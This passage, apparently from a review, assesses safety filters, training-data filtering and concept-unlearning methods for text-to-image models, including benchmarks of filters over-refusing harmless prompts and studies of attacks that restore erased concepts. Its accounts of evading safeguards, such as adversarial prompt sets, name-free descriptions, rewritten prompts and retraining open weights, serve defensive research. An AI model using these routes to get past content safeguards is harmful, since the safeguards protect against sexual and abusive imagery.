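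Yang and colleagues' own detector did best in the retest, with 91% and 94%. It uses the noise that the diffusion model predicts at an early denoising step, rather than the prompt or the finished picture. This is attractive because the model has already begun to interpret the prompt by then. But they trained the detector on I2P prompts and photo captions and tested it on the same seven categories of unsafe content, while the rival filters came from elsewhere, so it is hard to tell how well it would do on unfamiliar data.

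### Where to set the threshold

One of the competing filters was OpenAI's moderation service, used here to classify text. Its AUC of 0.89 means it ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones quite reliably, but its accuracy on plain prompts was only 57.5% because the threshold used let too many unsafe prompts through.

In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) turned news captions into harmful prompts, generated pictures with five open-weight models, and had eight people label 1,500 of them. They then tested three automatic moderators on the pictures. For sexual content, OpenAI's moderator had a precision of 98.2%, meaning that nearly everything it flagged was sexual, but a recall, or true positive rate, of only 30.4%. Amazon's Rekognition had a precision of 64.7% and a recall of 70.7%. Google's ShieldGemma was no better than guessing,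 with an AUC of 0.50.

Precision depends on how common the forbidden content is, so these percentages are easier to interpret as counts. The labels imply that about 184 of the 1,500 images had sexual content. OpenAI's moderator therefore found about 56 of them, missed about 128, and raised one false alarm. Rekognition found about 130 and raised about 71 false alarms, or 5% of the images without sexual content.

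In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, 100 of them forbidden, a filter with Rekognition's rates would catch 71 forbidden images and block more than 5,000 permitted ones. The second figure is probably too high, because many of the "safe" images in this test came from prompts asking for gore or hatred and were harder to judge than ordinary traffic. Still, a company might accept low recall in order to block fewer permitted images.

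The low recall is also partly due to disagreement about where sexual content begins. The main analysis counted "mild" images, which show suggestive poses or clothing without nudity, as unsafe. Counting them as safe raised the recall of OpenAI's moderator to 44.4%, with precision still at 96.5%.

A lower threshold would help OpenAI's moderator detect sexual content, where its AUC was 0.92, and self-harm, where its AUC was 0.95 but its recall was only 14.9%. For harmful stereotypes, all three moderators had AUCs just below 0.5, so no threshold could separate the harmful images from the others. OpenAI's and Google's products have no category for stereotypes, so Giakoumoglou and colleagues used the highest score from any category instead.

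### False alarms on harmless prompts

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to test how often systems block harmless prompts, whereas most tests of filters concentrate on harmful content that gets through. The benchmark has 4,600 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request to illustrate a tutorial on blowing things up with fireworks in the video game Minecraft, and 1,785 harmful ones for comparison. The researchers tested whole systems, including their filters, on the harmful prompts and a sample of the harmless ones. For the ChatGPT website, which they had to check by hand, they used only 100 prompts per category from each set.

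| System | What its filters judge | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 on the ChatGPT website | Probably prompt and image | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | Image | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | Prompt and image | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL·E 3 through the programming interface | Prompt and image | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Image | 2.0% | 3.0% |

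Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, keeping only harmless prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused, so these false alarm rates don't reflect what an ordinary user would see. The comparison between systems is more informative. Systems that were safer on harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.898 across systems and groups of categories. But DALL·E 3's programming interface did better than FLUX1.1 Pro on both measures, refusing more harmful prompts and only about half as many harmless ones.

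If harmless and harmful prompts are weighted equally, as in the formula above, that interface was about 69% accurate, the website 62%, and Stable Diffusion's image checker 51%. Even the best of the five systems was closer to chance on these borderline prompts than Latent Guard was on its own synonym test, though the prompts are too different for a direct comparison.

For illegal activities, two systems refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. The DALL·E 3 website refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%. One of the refused prompts asked for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes, while a realistic version of the same scene, set in a warehouse, was accepted. Cheng and colleagues attribute over-refusal partly to sensitive keywords. Keywords could explain the website's refusals, but not FLUX1.1 Pro's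 if its checker examines only the finished image, as they describe.

Another complication with image filters is that a harmless prompt can produce a harmful image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is useful for checking how often this happens because it refused almost nothing. Three vision-language models, by majority vote, classified 10.8% of its images from the harmless prompts as harmful. If a filter correctly withheld one of these images, the benchmark would still count it as refusing a harmless prompt.

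Rewriting prompts before they reached the filter reduced refusals. For illegal activities, for example, the website's refusal rate fell from 74% to 3%. But only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so many users would have got a picture of something they hadn't asked for.

### Prompts that offend only in some places

A filter may also lack the knowledge needed to recognise a harm. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) has 10,709 prompts for scenes that look ordinary in most of the world but carry an offensive meaning in one region. One describes a man in a bright green cap posing beside his wife and her colleague, which in parts of East Asia mocks him as a man whose wife is cheating on him. Native speakers reviewed the prompts. The benchmark also has 2,648 control prompts whose harm can be recognised without local knowledge, such as a hidden camera in a changing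 room.

When Jang and colleagues ran a subset of prompts through the prompt and image filters around five generators, 96.3% of the culture-specific prompts passed both. Between 83.6% and 90.7% of the controls also passed, depending on the generator, so the filters' lack of cultural knowledge does not explain most of the failure.

A separate test of Meta's Llama Guard 4, which judged only the prompts, supports the same conclusion. It blocked 54.4% of the culture-specific prompts and 50.5% of the controls. Its lowest rate was 37.1%, for religious offences, where the harm often lies in a symbol, but there were no religious controls for comparison. The Stable Diffusion safety checker, which judges images, passed 99.2% of the pictures from culture-specific prompts and 96.9% of those from controls. On a different benchmark, it passed only 35.8% of the pictures from sexual prompts, and Jang and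 colleagues describe it as essentially a detector of sexual content.

The better evidence for a cultural gap comes from an experiment in which Jang and colleagues used language models to rate the harm of each prompt from 0 to 10, with or without a description of the relevant region. The description raised the average for culture-specific prompts from 6.92 to 7.74 and left the average for control prompts almost unchanged. For the East Asian prompts, the average was 7.45 with no description, 7.16 with a description of Europe and 7.67 with the correct description. The increase therefore came from the regional information, not only from telling the model it was an expert. The task was easier than real filtering, though, because the model was told what kind of harm to look for.

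Some of these cases can't be classified correctly without information about who will see the picture. One prompt describes a football supporter holding up a scarf with the number 97, which the benchmark lists under mockery of disaster victims in Europe. A substring blocklist containing "97" would also block prompts that mention 1997. A learned filter could take the stadium and the scarf into account, but blocking the picture everywhere would be a false alarm in most places.

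### The model behind the filter

All of these tests measure detection. A filter can catch every forbidden prompt while the generator behind it can still draw the content, and an operator can fit the same filter to a model that never learned the concept. Giakoumoglou and colleagues switched off the external safety filters when they made their images, so their human labels reflect what the models themselves produce. Of the images made from sexually explicit prompts, 47.6% had sexual content, a figure that does not depend on the recall of OpenAI's moderator.

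Relying on the moderator alone can affect conclusions about which models produce more explicit content. On the full set of images made from sexual prompts, OpenAI's moderator flagged 45.8% of those from AbsoluteReality, a community-tuned model, but only 10.4% of those from FLUX.1-dev. Giakoumoglou and colleagues take this as confirmation that community-tuned models are more prone to explicit content. The human labels on 50 images per model put FLUX.1-dev first, at 66%, and AbsoluteReality second, at 54%. These samples are too small to show which of the two ranks higher, but the gap between 10.4% and 66% for FLUX.1-dev is too large to be chance. Either the moderator misses FLUX.1-dev's images much more often, or many of them are too mild for it to flag. Studies of unlearning that count residual nudity with an automatic detector run the same risk, because a model can appear to have lost a concept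 when the detector has only failed to recognise it.

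## Models trained from scratch on filtered data

A developer can also run blocklists and learned filters over the training images before training. If the filter caught every picture of a concept, there would be nothing to unlearn and no safety filter for users to switch off. But filters miss pictures, and a model can combine things it learned separately into images that weren't in its training data. Measuring how much that matters requires training a model on the filtered data and checking what it still generates.

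### Stable Diffusion 2

The best-known attempt is Stable Diffusion 2, which Stability AI released in November 2022. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company trained it from scratch on part of LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion captioned web images, after removing explicit pornography with a learned filter. The filter estimates the probability that each image is unsafe, and Stability AI set the cut-off at 0.1, which discards even images that are probably harmless. Fortune (2022) reported that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that Stability AI had to stop people generating either children or pornography, since a model that can draw both might combine them.

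The strict cut-off seems to have made the model worse at generating ordinary pictures of people. In December 2022, Stability AI loosened the filter to reduce false positives and trained the model further with the new setting. The resulting version, 2.1, rendered anatomy and hands better, according to *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022).

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies that found that Stable Diffusion 2 models could still generate sexually explicit images. One is the paper that introduced ESD.

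The filter's effect is hard to isolate because Stability AI changed other things at the same time. Users noticed that the new model no longer imitated the artist Greg Rutkowski on request. But Mostaque said the company hadn't filtered artists out, and Fortune attributes the change to the way the tool encodes data. A new text encoder can make a concept seem to disappear by weakening the link between its name and its pictures, even if the model trained on all of those pictures. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Mostaque also told critics they could train the model further on the removed content. Because the model's weights are open, users could try to undo the filtering this way.

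### Two models that differ only in the filter

Creţu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data was filtered. They tested whether removing images of children from the data would stop a model from producing sexual images of children. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit, recommend removing images of children from datasets that include adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

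Removing only the illegal images would not be enough, since a model could combine children with adult sexual content. The developer has to remove one of the two, and Creţu and colleagues chose children because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Removing all people would be safer still, but few users would want the resulting model. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model trained that way, and its developers could not get it to draw people.

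For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers could not test for the abuse images. They instead used a child wearing glasses as a harmless proxy, with the glasses standing for the sexual content. Like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether they look like a child.

The experiments used CC3M, which has 2.3 million web images with cleaned-up captions, and LAION-Face, which has 34.3 million images containing a face, with largely unedited web captions. The models had the same architecture as Stable Diffusion 1. Each filtered model started from the same weights as its unfiltered counterpart and was trained on the data in the same order.

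### What captions reveal

To choose a filter, Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 ways of detecting children on hand-labelled samples of both datasets. Their shortest blocklist had two entries, "child" and "children". The next had 211, including common synonyms, plurals and misspellings. The longest had 556 and added words that often mean something else, such as "munchkin". Each cell in the table gives the true positive rate for child images, followed by the false positive rate.

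| Detector | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| 2 terms, whole words | 10.6% / 0.3% | 5.5% / 0.5% |
| 211 terms, whole words | 39.5% / 3.6% | 28.3% / 2.7% |
| 556 terms, whole words | 46.0% / 6.7% | 32.5% / 4.2% |
| 556 terms, substrings | 57.0% / 24.7% | 37.6% / 14.8% |
| Language model reading the caption | 58.8% / 5.9% | 67.5% / 7.0% |
| Vision-language model seeing the image and caption | 89.8% / 13.0% | 85.7% / 3.9% |
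| The same, plus 556 terms as substrings | 93.9% / 35.0% | 87.3% / 18.1% |

Synonyms explain only part of the blocklists' failure. The language model, DeepSeek-V3, could recognise synonyms but still missed 41% of the child images in CC3M. Captions are harder to filter with a blocklist than prompts are, because a caption can leave out what the picture already shows, while a prompt has to tell the generator what the user wants.

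Substring matching finds "brat" in "celebration", which helps to explain its many false alarms. It detects more images of children than whole-word matching does, but the extra matches were about as informative as choosing images at random. The published rates imply that, among the CC3M images that whole-word matching let through, substring matching flagged about 20% of those with children and 19% of those without. On LAION-Face, the figures were about 8% and 11%. These estimates assume that substring matching catches everything that whole-word matching does.

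Creţu and colleagues nevertheless combined the long substring list with the vision-language model in their final filter, because the combination detected the most children in CC3M. In the sample of about 10,000 images, adding the list caught roughly 70 more images of children but also wrongly flagged 1,800 more images.

### How many pictures the filter missed

About 41.9% of CC3M's images contain people, 16.9% of those show a child, and the filter missed 6.1% of the child images. That leaves

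$$2{,}267{,}817 \times 0.419 \times 0.169 \times 0.061 \approx 9{,}800$$

pictures of children in the training data. The filter removed 27.2% of the whole dataset, or about 617,000 images, and by the same arithmetic only about 151,000 of them showed children. It therefore discarded three other pictures for every picture of a child. The share of child images fell from 7% to 0.6%.

Far more child images, about 519,000, remained in LAION-Face because it is a larger dataset and the filter caught only 87.3% of its child images. That rate was measured on just 237 labelled child images, so it could easily be off by four percentage points. A different combination, Amazon's Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3, detected 92.4%, but the researchers found it too slow and expensive to run on the whole dataset.

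Creţu and colleagues calculate that, with the best detectors, checking a still larger collection of two billion images one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years. A company can run many copies of a detector in parallel, but it has to pay for the hardware.

### How many attempts it takes

The researchers measured difficulty by the number of images someone has to generate to get the forbidden one. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

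$$1 - (1-r)^n$$

and the difficulty is the smallest $n$ for which this reaches a chosen probability, here 95%. When $r$ is one half, five attempts are enough. When $r$ is small, $n$ is roughly $3/r$, so a developer who wants to force people to make a thousand attempts has to bring $r$ down to about 0.3%.

The images were judged by 1,135 people, and at least three rated each image. A rating counted as a success if the person was at least slightly confident that the image showed a child wearing glasses. With prompts the researchers wrote themselves, 12 attempts were enough for the filtered CC3M model and 9 for the filtered LAION-Face model. An automated search for better prompts lowered these numbers to 9 and 7. Both methods required only the ability to send prompts and see the results.

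Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate between 22% and 24%, even though the filter had removed 94% of the child images.

However, the filter did make the children in the generated images look older. With the researchers' own prompts, the average age that raters gave them rose from 7.6 to 15.0 on CC3M and from 7.4 to 15.4 on LAION-Face. The detectors may miss teenagers more often than small children, which would leave mostly teenagers among the children in the filtered data. The age shift also affects how to interpret the number of attempts, because raters can easily disagree about whether someone who looks 15 is under 18, and every rating of "slightly confident" counted as a success. The filter would look more effective under a narrower definition of success.

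The proxy images were all meant to show faces, and anyone whose body was visible was dressed. The experiment shows that a filter with a high detection rate can fail to prevent a simple combination of two concepts. It can't show how many attempts it would take to generate the illegal content, and Creţu and colleagues say that a model's abilities may differ between the proxy and that content.

### Further training and a perfect filter

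For open-weight models, the number of attempts matters less than the effort of retraining. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a good defence would make restoring a concept about as much work as training a new model. Their filter fell far short of this. After brief further training on ordinary pictures of children, the filtered LAION-Face model needed no more attempts than the unfiltered one, and the filtered CC3M model needed one more. The children in their images still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models.

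A better detector would not solve this problem, as a separate test with the Pokémon Sprigatito shows. Its makers introduced it in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training, so the model's training data was in effect perfectly filtered for the character. The researchers prompted the model with the name and 20 descriptions, five times each, and never got a Sprigatito. After they trained it further on pictures of the character, it could draw Sprigatito wearing glasses in more than 80 of 100 images. This held even when they replaced the name with a scrambled one so that the model could not rely on "gatito", Spanish for "little cat".

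Descriptions without the name produced nearly half of He and colleagues' copyrighted characters, but never produced Sprigatito. This suggests that descriptions of Mario work because the model was trained on images of Mario, and that a user without access to the weights can't easily get around a complete filter. The evidence is thin, though, because no successes in about 100 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 3%, and because a new character is harder to assemble from familiar parts than a child in glasses.

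### Damage to related concepts

Removing pictures of children from the training data also removes everything else in those pictures. To measure how well the models could still generate other content, Creţu and colleagues prompted them for a "playground", a "woman" and a "mother", 50 times each.

On LAION-Face, raters' confidence that an image showed a playground fell by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. On CC3M, the drop was not statistically significant. The researchers think the results differ because every LAION-Face image contains a face, and the faces in playgrounds mostly belong to children, so the filter removed most of the playgrounds. More than half of CC3M's images contain no people, so the model still had plenty of empty playgrounds to learn from.

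Mothers in the generated images looked older after filtering, by about 12 years on CC3M and 9 on LAION-Face, presumably because mothers photographed with small children tend to be young. On LAION-Face, they were also more likely to appear as paintings or dolls than as photographs. But on CC3M, raters were more confident that the image showed an adult woman, perhaps because fewer children appeared with her.

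Most of this would not have shown up in an overall quality score. The researchers also calculated CMMD, a newer alternative to FID, on four sets of captions for each dataset and found no significant change in six of the eight comparisons.

False alarms explain only part of the damage. Creţu and colleagues trained two more models with filters that flagged far fewer childless images. On LAION-Face, mothers were no longer significantly older, but playgrounds were still much rarer than in the unfiltered model's images. On CC3M, the new filter unexpectedly harmed the generation of playgrounds more than the original had. They trained only one model with each filter, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

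### How many pictures a model needs

The models in these experiments were small, while commercial developers train on billions of images. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work even less well at that scale, because a filter with the same detection rate would miss more unwanted images. Their prediction assumes that the number of missed images matters more than their share of the dataset.

In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimated that a model must be trained on 200 to 700 pictures of a person or an art style before its imitations become recognisable. The number depends on the model and the type of concept.

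Training a new model for every possible number of pictures would be very expensive, so the researchers compared different concepts within existing models. They took groups of 400 people or artists, counted each one's pictures in the training data, and generated 1,000 images for each name. A face- or style-recognition model scored how closely the generated images resembled the real ones. They then sorted the names by number of pictures and looked for the threshold where the scores jumped. As a check, they trained models on varying numbers of pictures of new concepts, and the resulting thresholds were within 10% of the estimates.

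An earlier version of the study, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), gives the thresholds for three Stable Diffusion models.

| Group | Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 |
| Politicians | 234 | 369 |
| Classical art styles | 112 | 185 |
| Modern art styles | 198 | 241 |

Version 2.1's training collection was about two and a half times as large. If a concept's share of the data determined the thresholds, they should have risen by the same factor, but they rose by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.7. This supports Creţu and colleagues' argument, but the text encoder also changed, and Verma and colleagues suspect that this change caused the whole increase.

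The thresholds are averages for a group, and some pictures affect what a model learns more than others. Politicians may have a lower threshold than celebrities because about twice as many of their pictures show one person alone. One celebrity had 706 pictures, but only six showed her alone, and she was still hard to recognise in the generated images.

The study also includes an example of what a caption blocklist can miss when it has only one version of a name. Stable Diffusion drew the actor Thandiwe Newton far better than expected from the 172 pictures captioned with that name. Another 12,177 pictures had captions that called her "Thandie". A blocklist containing only "Thandiwe Newton" would have left all of those in place, and since the text encoder gives the two names almost identical embeddings, a prompt with the blocked spelling would probably still have produced her likeness.

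Combining the two sets of results gives a rough idea of which concepts a filter can remove. A filter that misses 6.1% of pictures, as the one for CC3M did, can bring the number of pictures of a celebrity below the threshold of 364 only if the collection started with fewer than about 6,000. The same filter would leave about 13,000 of the roughly 213,000 pictures in Van Gogh's style in the training data. To get below the threshold for classical styles, a developer would have to catch more than 99.9% of the 213,000. For a painter with only a thousand pictures online, the filter would probably be enough.

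## Experiments comparing one keyword with many prompts

Most developers can't afford to retrain a model on better-filtered data, so they edit the one they have. The algebra of those edits doesn't show whether targeting many prompts works better than targeting one keyword. Extra prompts could cover more descriptions of Mario, but they could also do more damage to the model's images of Luigi. Pham and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by targeting many prompts in five existing unlearning methods and comparing each with its keyword version. They call this addition Diversified Unlearning.

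Their most informative result comes from erasing five objects at once: cassette players, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and French horns. The scores below are the share of images in which a classifier did not list the object among its top five guesses, so higher is better. AP (Adversarial Preservation) is a method related to ESD that looks for the concepts an edit would harm most and protects them.

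| Test prompt | ESD, keyword | ESD, widened | AP, keyword | AP, widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain name | 0.934 | 0.692 | 0.966 | 0.696 |
| Object in a scene | 0.644 | 0.864 | 0.762 | 0.892 |
| Close-up | 0.774 | 0.854 | 0.878 | 0.880 |
| Mid-range view | 0.698 | 0.810 | 0.754 | 0.814 |
| Long-range view | 0.722 | 0.886 | 0.786 | 0.898 |

The keyword versions were trained on wording like "Image of Cassette Player". When the prompt described the cassette player on a stage floor during band practice, ESD's failure rate rose from about 7% to 36%. But the widened version, which was trained on scenes like that one, failed on 31% of the plain prompts. Each version works best on the kind of wording it was trained on, and training on the wider target doesn't fully cover the plain prompts.

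The last three rows are a fairer test because neither version trained on those views. Widening raised ESD's average score on these rows from 0.731 to 0.850 and AP's from 0.806 to 0.864. The widened versions may still have a slight advantage, since some of these prompts also describe a setting, such as a wooden desk.

### Adding contexts to the name

For methods that train the noise prediction, Pham and colleagues combine the concept's name with varied contexts and minimise the average of

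$$\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c + c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c + c_a)\|^2$$

over those contexts. Here $c_e$ is the name, $c_a$ is the anchor, $c$ is a context such as "waving", and the plus sign means joining pieces of text. The edited model ($\theta'$) learns to respond to "Barack Obama waving" as the original ($\theta$) responds to "a man waving". Because the context appears on both sides, training has no reason to damage waving. If the original method has a term that protects other concepts, they keep it, but they don't add one.

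A language model writes the contexts. The researchers then generate several images from each prompt and keep only the prompts that reliably produce the concept. They used 20 prompts per concept in the main experiments, but far fewer may be enough. When they erased the actor Henry Cavill with ESD, the average resemblance to him was 8.20% with the keyword, 0.35% with five prompts and 0.05% with either 20 or 50. (This is the GPT-score described earlier, in which a vision-language model rates the likeness.)

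More detailed prompts improved erasure only up to a point. A prompt describing Cavill listening to a man beside a bookshelf had about the right level of detail, but one describing him jogging across a bridge at dawn beside a man in a campaign T-shirt had too much and made erasure worse. Pham and colleagues think the scenery and the other man increasingly dominate the picture during denoising, so less of the training signal concerns Cavill's face.

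Small differences in these scores don't mean much, because the scores vary between tables for what appears to be the same experiment. Keyword ESD has a resemblance of 8.20% in one table and 7.35% in another, and its preservation score differs by more than two points between them.

Kumari and colleagues had already trained on varied prompts in 2023, but their method, Concept Ablation, is not among the five compared here.

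### Mixing embeddings

UCE, which calculates new attention matrices from text embeddings, needs a different addition. The text encoder spreads the meaning of a context through the whole prompt's embedding, so mapping "Henry Cavill waving" to the anchor can also erase waving. Pham and colleagues report that this often severely damaged unrelated content.

They instead move the name's embedding slightly towards those of related phrases, such as "a man" or "an actor". For each piece $i$ of the prompt that belongs to the name, the new target is

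$$f^i = \alpha\,\tau(c_e)^i + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\tau(c)^i$$

where $\tau$ is the text encoder and $C$ is the set of phrases, usually five. The other pieces of the prompt, such as "a photo of", stay as they are. UCE then solves its usual least-squares problem with $f$ in place of the name's embedding, and with the phrases in $C$ on the preserved list.

The widened UCE uses $\alpha = 0.999$, so its target is 99.9% the keyword. As written, the formula also averages the five phrases into one. The target is therefore a single point very close to the keyword, which makes the widened UCE a doubtful example of broad-target unlearning.

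The mixing must stay slight because more of it ruins preservation. The next table shows results from erasing ten celebrities at once. Lower values are better for the erased celebrities, and higher values are better for the others.

| $\alpha$ | Resemblance to erased celebrities | Resemblance to other celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Plain UCE | 4.48 | 31.42 |
| 0.999 | 2.83 | 24.40 |
| 0.99 | 2.79 | 23.00 |
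| 0.95 | 3.05 | 15.37 |
| 0.9 | 2.53 | 13.10 |

Pham and colleagues give a geometric reason. If you mix the name's embedding $x$ with a vector of $d$ random numbers, the cosine between the mixture and $x$ is roughly

$$\frac{\alpha\|x\|}{\sqrt{\alpha^2\|x\|^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 d}}$$

With a large $d$, even a small share of the random vector could outweigh $x$. The paper concludes that a lower $\alpha$ makes the target vaguer and so weakens erasure. But in the table, erasure hardly changes while preservation drops sharply. The formula also assumes that the added vector is much longer than $x$. "A man" passes through the same encoder as the name, so its embedding should have a similar length. In that case $d$ cancels out, and the cosine at $\alpha = 0.9$ is still about 0.994. Another test in the paper also suggests that a 10% change has little effect, since the unmodified model produced nudity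 in all 100 images after 10% noise was added to the embedding of "nudity".

A more likely explanation is that "a man" overlaps with every male celebrity, so giving it a larger share of the target spreads the damage. Pham and colleagues also tried mixing in random noise instead of related phrases. With $\alpha$ at 0.999, the noise erased the ten celebrities equally well (2.85 against 2.83) and preserved the others better than either the phrases or plain UCE, at 36.95. They offer a similar explanation for this result. There's little sign, then, that the meaning of the added phrases helps UCE.

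### Ten celebrities at once

The same experiment gives the clearest evidence for widening the noise-prediction methods. It tested erasure on 2,000 prompts about the ten celebrities and preservation on 1,500 prompts about 15 others. Two more methods are relevant here: AGE, the method by Bui and colleagues that chooses a different anchor for each concept, and ACE (Anti-Editing Concept Erasure), which also changes the model's prediction for a blank prompt. Guidance uses that prediction at every step, whatever the user typed.

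| Method | Erased, keyword | Erased, widened | Others, keyword | Others, widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.78 | 5.50 | 31.68 | 46.15 |
| AP | 13.55 | 6.10 | 14.97 | 51.15 |
| AGE | 18.84 | 12.59 | 6.98 | 12.59 |
| ACE | 29.45 | 13.53 | 76.72 | 75.05 |
| UCE | 4.48 | 2.83 | 31.42 | 24.40 |

With a single keyword, AP left the model drawing the celebrities it was supposed to keep scarcely better than the ten it was supposed to erase. In effect, AP had damaged the model's ability to draw celebrities in general. Using many prompts instead cut the resemblance to the erased ten by more than half and more than tripled the resemblance to the others, which is hard to explain as a trade-off between erasing some celebrities and keeping others. ACE also erased much better with many prompts, and the resemblance to the other celebrities barely fell.

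Before widening, AGE drew the erased celebrities better than the preserved ones, and widening only made the two equal. UCE preserved the other celebrities less well after widening, according to the vision-language model. CLIP scores and a measure of visual similarity indicated better preservation, and Pham and colleagues counted the result as an improvement. They don't report checking the vision-language model's ratings against people's, so it's hard to know which measure to trust.

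For some methods, the number of targets mattered more than the wording. Plain UCE scored 88.97 on the other celebrities after erasing only Cavill, but 31.42 after erasing ten people.

### Nudity

On the standard prompts, the unmodified model's images had 743 detections of exposed body parts. Keyword ESD reduced this to 377 and widened ESD to 212. Keyword AP reduced it to 355 and widened AP to 172.

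The improvement extended beyond mild categories such as armpits and feet. For female breasts, buttocks and genitals combined, widening lowered ESD's detections from 163 to 88 and AP's from 165 to 72. UCE's total fell only from 253 to 196, and its detections of female breasts rose from 56 to 62. ACE got slightly worse, going from 39 to 49, though its keyword version had already removed about 95% of the detections.

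To remove nudity, the researchers trained the cross-attention layers, although they note that earlier work commonly trained the other layers. Gandikota and colleagues had recommended training those other layers to remove nudity. If the keyword versions followed that advice, the comparison changes both the prompts and the layers, so the prompts may not account for all of the improvement.

ESD and AP appeared to preserve other content well, as their FID on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, improved slightly. But *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that most concepts in COCO are only weakly related to the erased one. The scores could therefore miss damage to concepts closer to nudity, such as swimwear or classical sculpture.

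### How consistent the gains are

Pham and colleagues describe their method as consistently better than the keyword versions. They compared the keyword and widened versions of five methods on five kinds of concept, scoring erasure and preservation separately, for 50 comparisons. The widened versions won 36, tied 6 and lost 8. The description is fair for ESD and AP, whose widened versions won 19 comparisons and lost none. The widened version of ACE won four and lost four.

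The scoring was also rather generous. The researchers called it a tie when UCE erased Mario, even though the resemblance rose from 21.78 to 26.58 after widening.

For the five objects, the effect of widening depended on the method. Preservation is the share of images of other objects that the classifier recognised with its first guess, which was 0.824 for the unmodified model. Widening raised preservation from 0.470 to 0.730 for ESD and from 0.606 to 0.741 for AP, and it also improved erasure. For AGE and ACE, widening improved erasure but lowered preservation, from 0.772 to 0.574 for AGE and from 0.605 to 0.436 for ACE. For AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarially found prompts, widening raised preservation from 0.459 to 0.732 and reduced erasure only slightly.

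For the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, preservation improved but erasure changed little, except with ACE, where erasure got worse. Pham and colleagues suspect that their prompts were the cause. The language model had suggested subjects McKernan never painted, such as a fox with a bushy tail, so the training images may have contained too little of the style.

### Prompts without the name

All the widened targets for Mario still include his name. To test what happens without it, the researchers used one description of a moustached Italian plumber that also mentions Nintendo and his fictional home, and generated 200 images. The table shows their average resemblance to Mario.

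| Method | Keyword | Widened |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 77.25 | 84.63 |
| ESD | 48.50 | 59.13 |
| AP | 38.13 | 33.75 |
| AGE | 15.38 | 9.38 |
| ACE | 1.38 | 5.25 |

Three of the five methods got worse, including ESD. ESD had improved on every kind of prompt that named Mario. For example, widening lowered its score from 17.88 to 6.00 on prompts that put him beside another character.

The design of the method could explain this. In ESD's new objective, the context appears on both the target side and the anchor side, so training targets only the name. UCE goes further and explicitly preserves related phrases. For Mario, those phrases included "plumber", which is also in the description. All 200 images come from a single description, so a different one might give a different ranking. Still, the result fits the earlier analysis, in which an edit aimed at the name misses whatever the description doesn't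 share with the name.

Widening also mattered less here than the choice of method. With a single keyword, ACE did better on the nameless description than any other method did after widening. A plausible reason is that ACE changes the blank-prompt prediction, which affects every prompt.

In *CoreUnlearn*, Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026) argue that such methods are limited by what text can represent and are very sensitive to the choice of anchor. *Beyond Text Prompts* therefore defines the target with images as well as text.

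### Attempts to bring the concept back

Describing a target without naming it requires no special access. Pham and colleagues also tried a noise-based attack, in which someone who runs the model adds extra noise while it generates an image. On the ten erased celebrities, the resemblance under this attack was 39.63 for keyword AP and 14.94 for widened AP. Widening ESD reduced the resemblance by a similar proportion, from 28.19 to 11.75. But on the five objects, widening made AP slightly worse.

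They take such results as a sign that widening moves a method from avoidance, where the word no longer leads to the concept, towards destruction, where the concept itself becomes improbable. Lu and colleagues predicted that destruction would make recovery harder but do more damage to related concepts. The results fit only the first half of that prediction, because widened AP did much less damage to related concepts. The attack still worked to some extent, more than doubling the resemblance for widened AP from 6.10 to 14.94.

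The nudity experiments used Ring-A-Bell, a collection of prompts that an automated search had optimised to get past removal methods. Anyone who can submit text to the generator can use them. Across three sets of prompts, the attack succeeded 46–54% of the time against keyword AP and 39–41% against widened AP. The percentages imply about 95 prompts per set, so in one set successes fell from 44 to 37, which could be chance. The attack's success rate fell far more against ESD, from 61–66% to 22–37%, but rose against AGE on all three sets. Almost no attacks succeeded against either version of ACE.

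### Other ways to widen the target

*CRCE* describes a method that does put name-free descriptions in the target. A language model lists other expressions for the concept, such as "Disney's iconic mascot" for Mickey Mouse, and a separate list of neighbours to keep. The method then adds two terms to ESD's loss:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{c'} w_{c'}\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c') - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r} w_r\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(r) - \epsilon_{\theta}(r)\|^2$$

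The $M$ expressions $c'$ move towards the same target as the name, and the $N$ neighbours $r$ stay where they are. The weights $w$, from 0.2 to 1, reflect how confident the language model is that each item belongs on its list.

The researchers erased objects, characters and celebrities, and held back some expressions of these concepts and some neighbouring concepts for testing. Each figure is the share of images in which a vision-language model recognised the concept.

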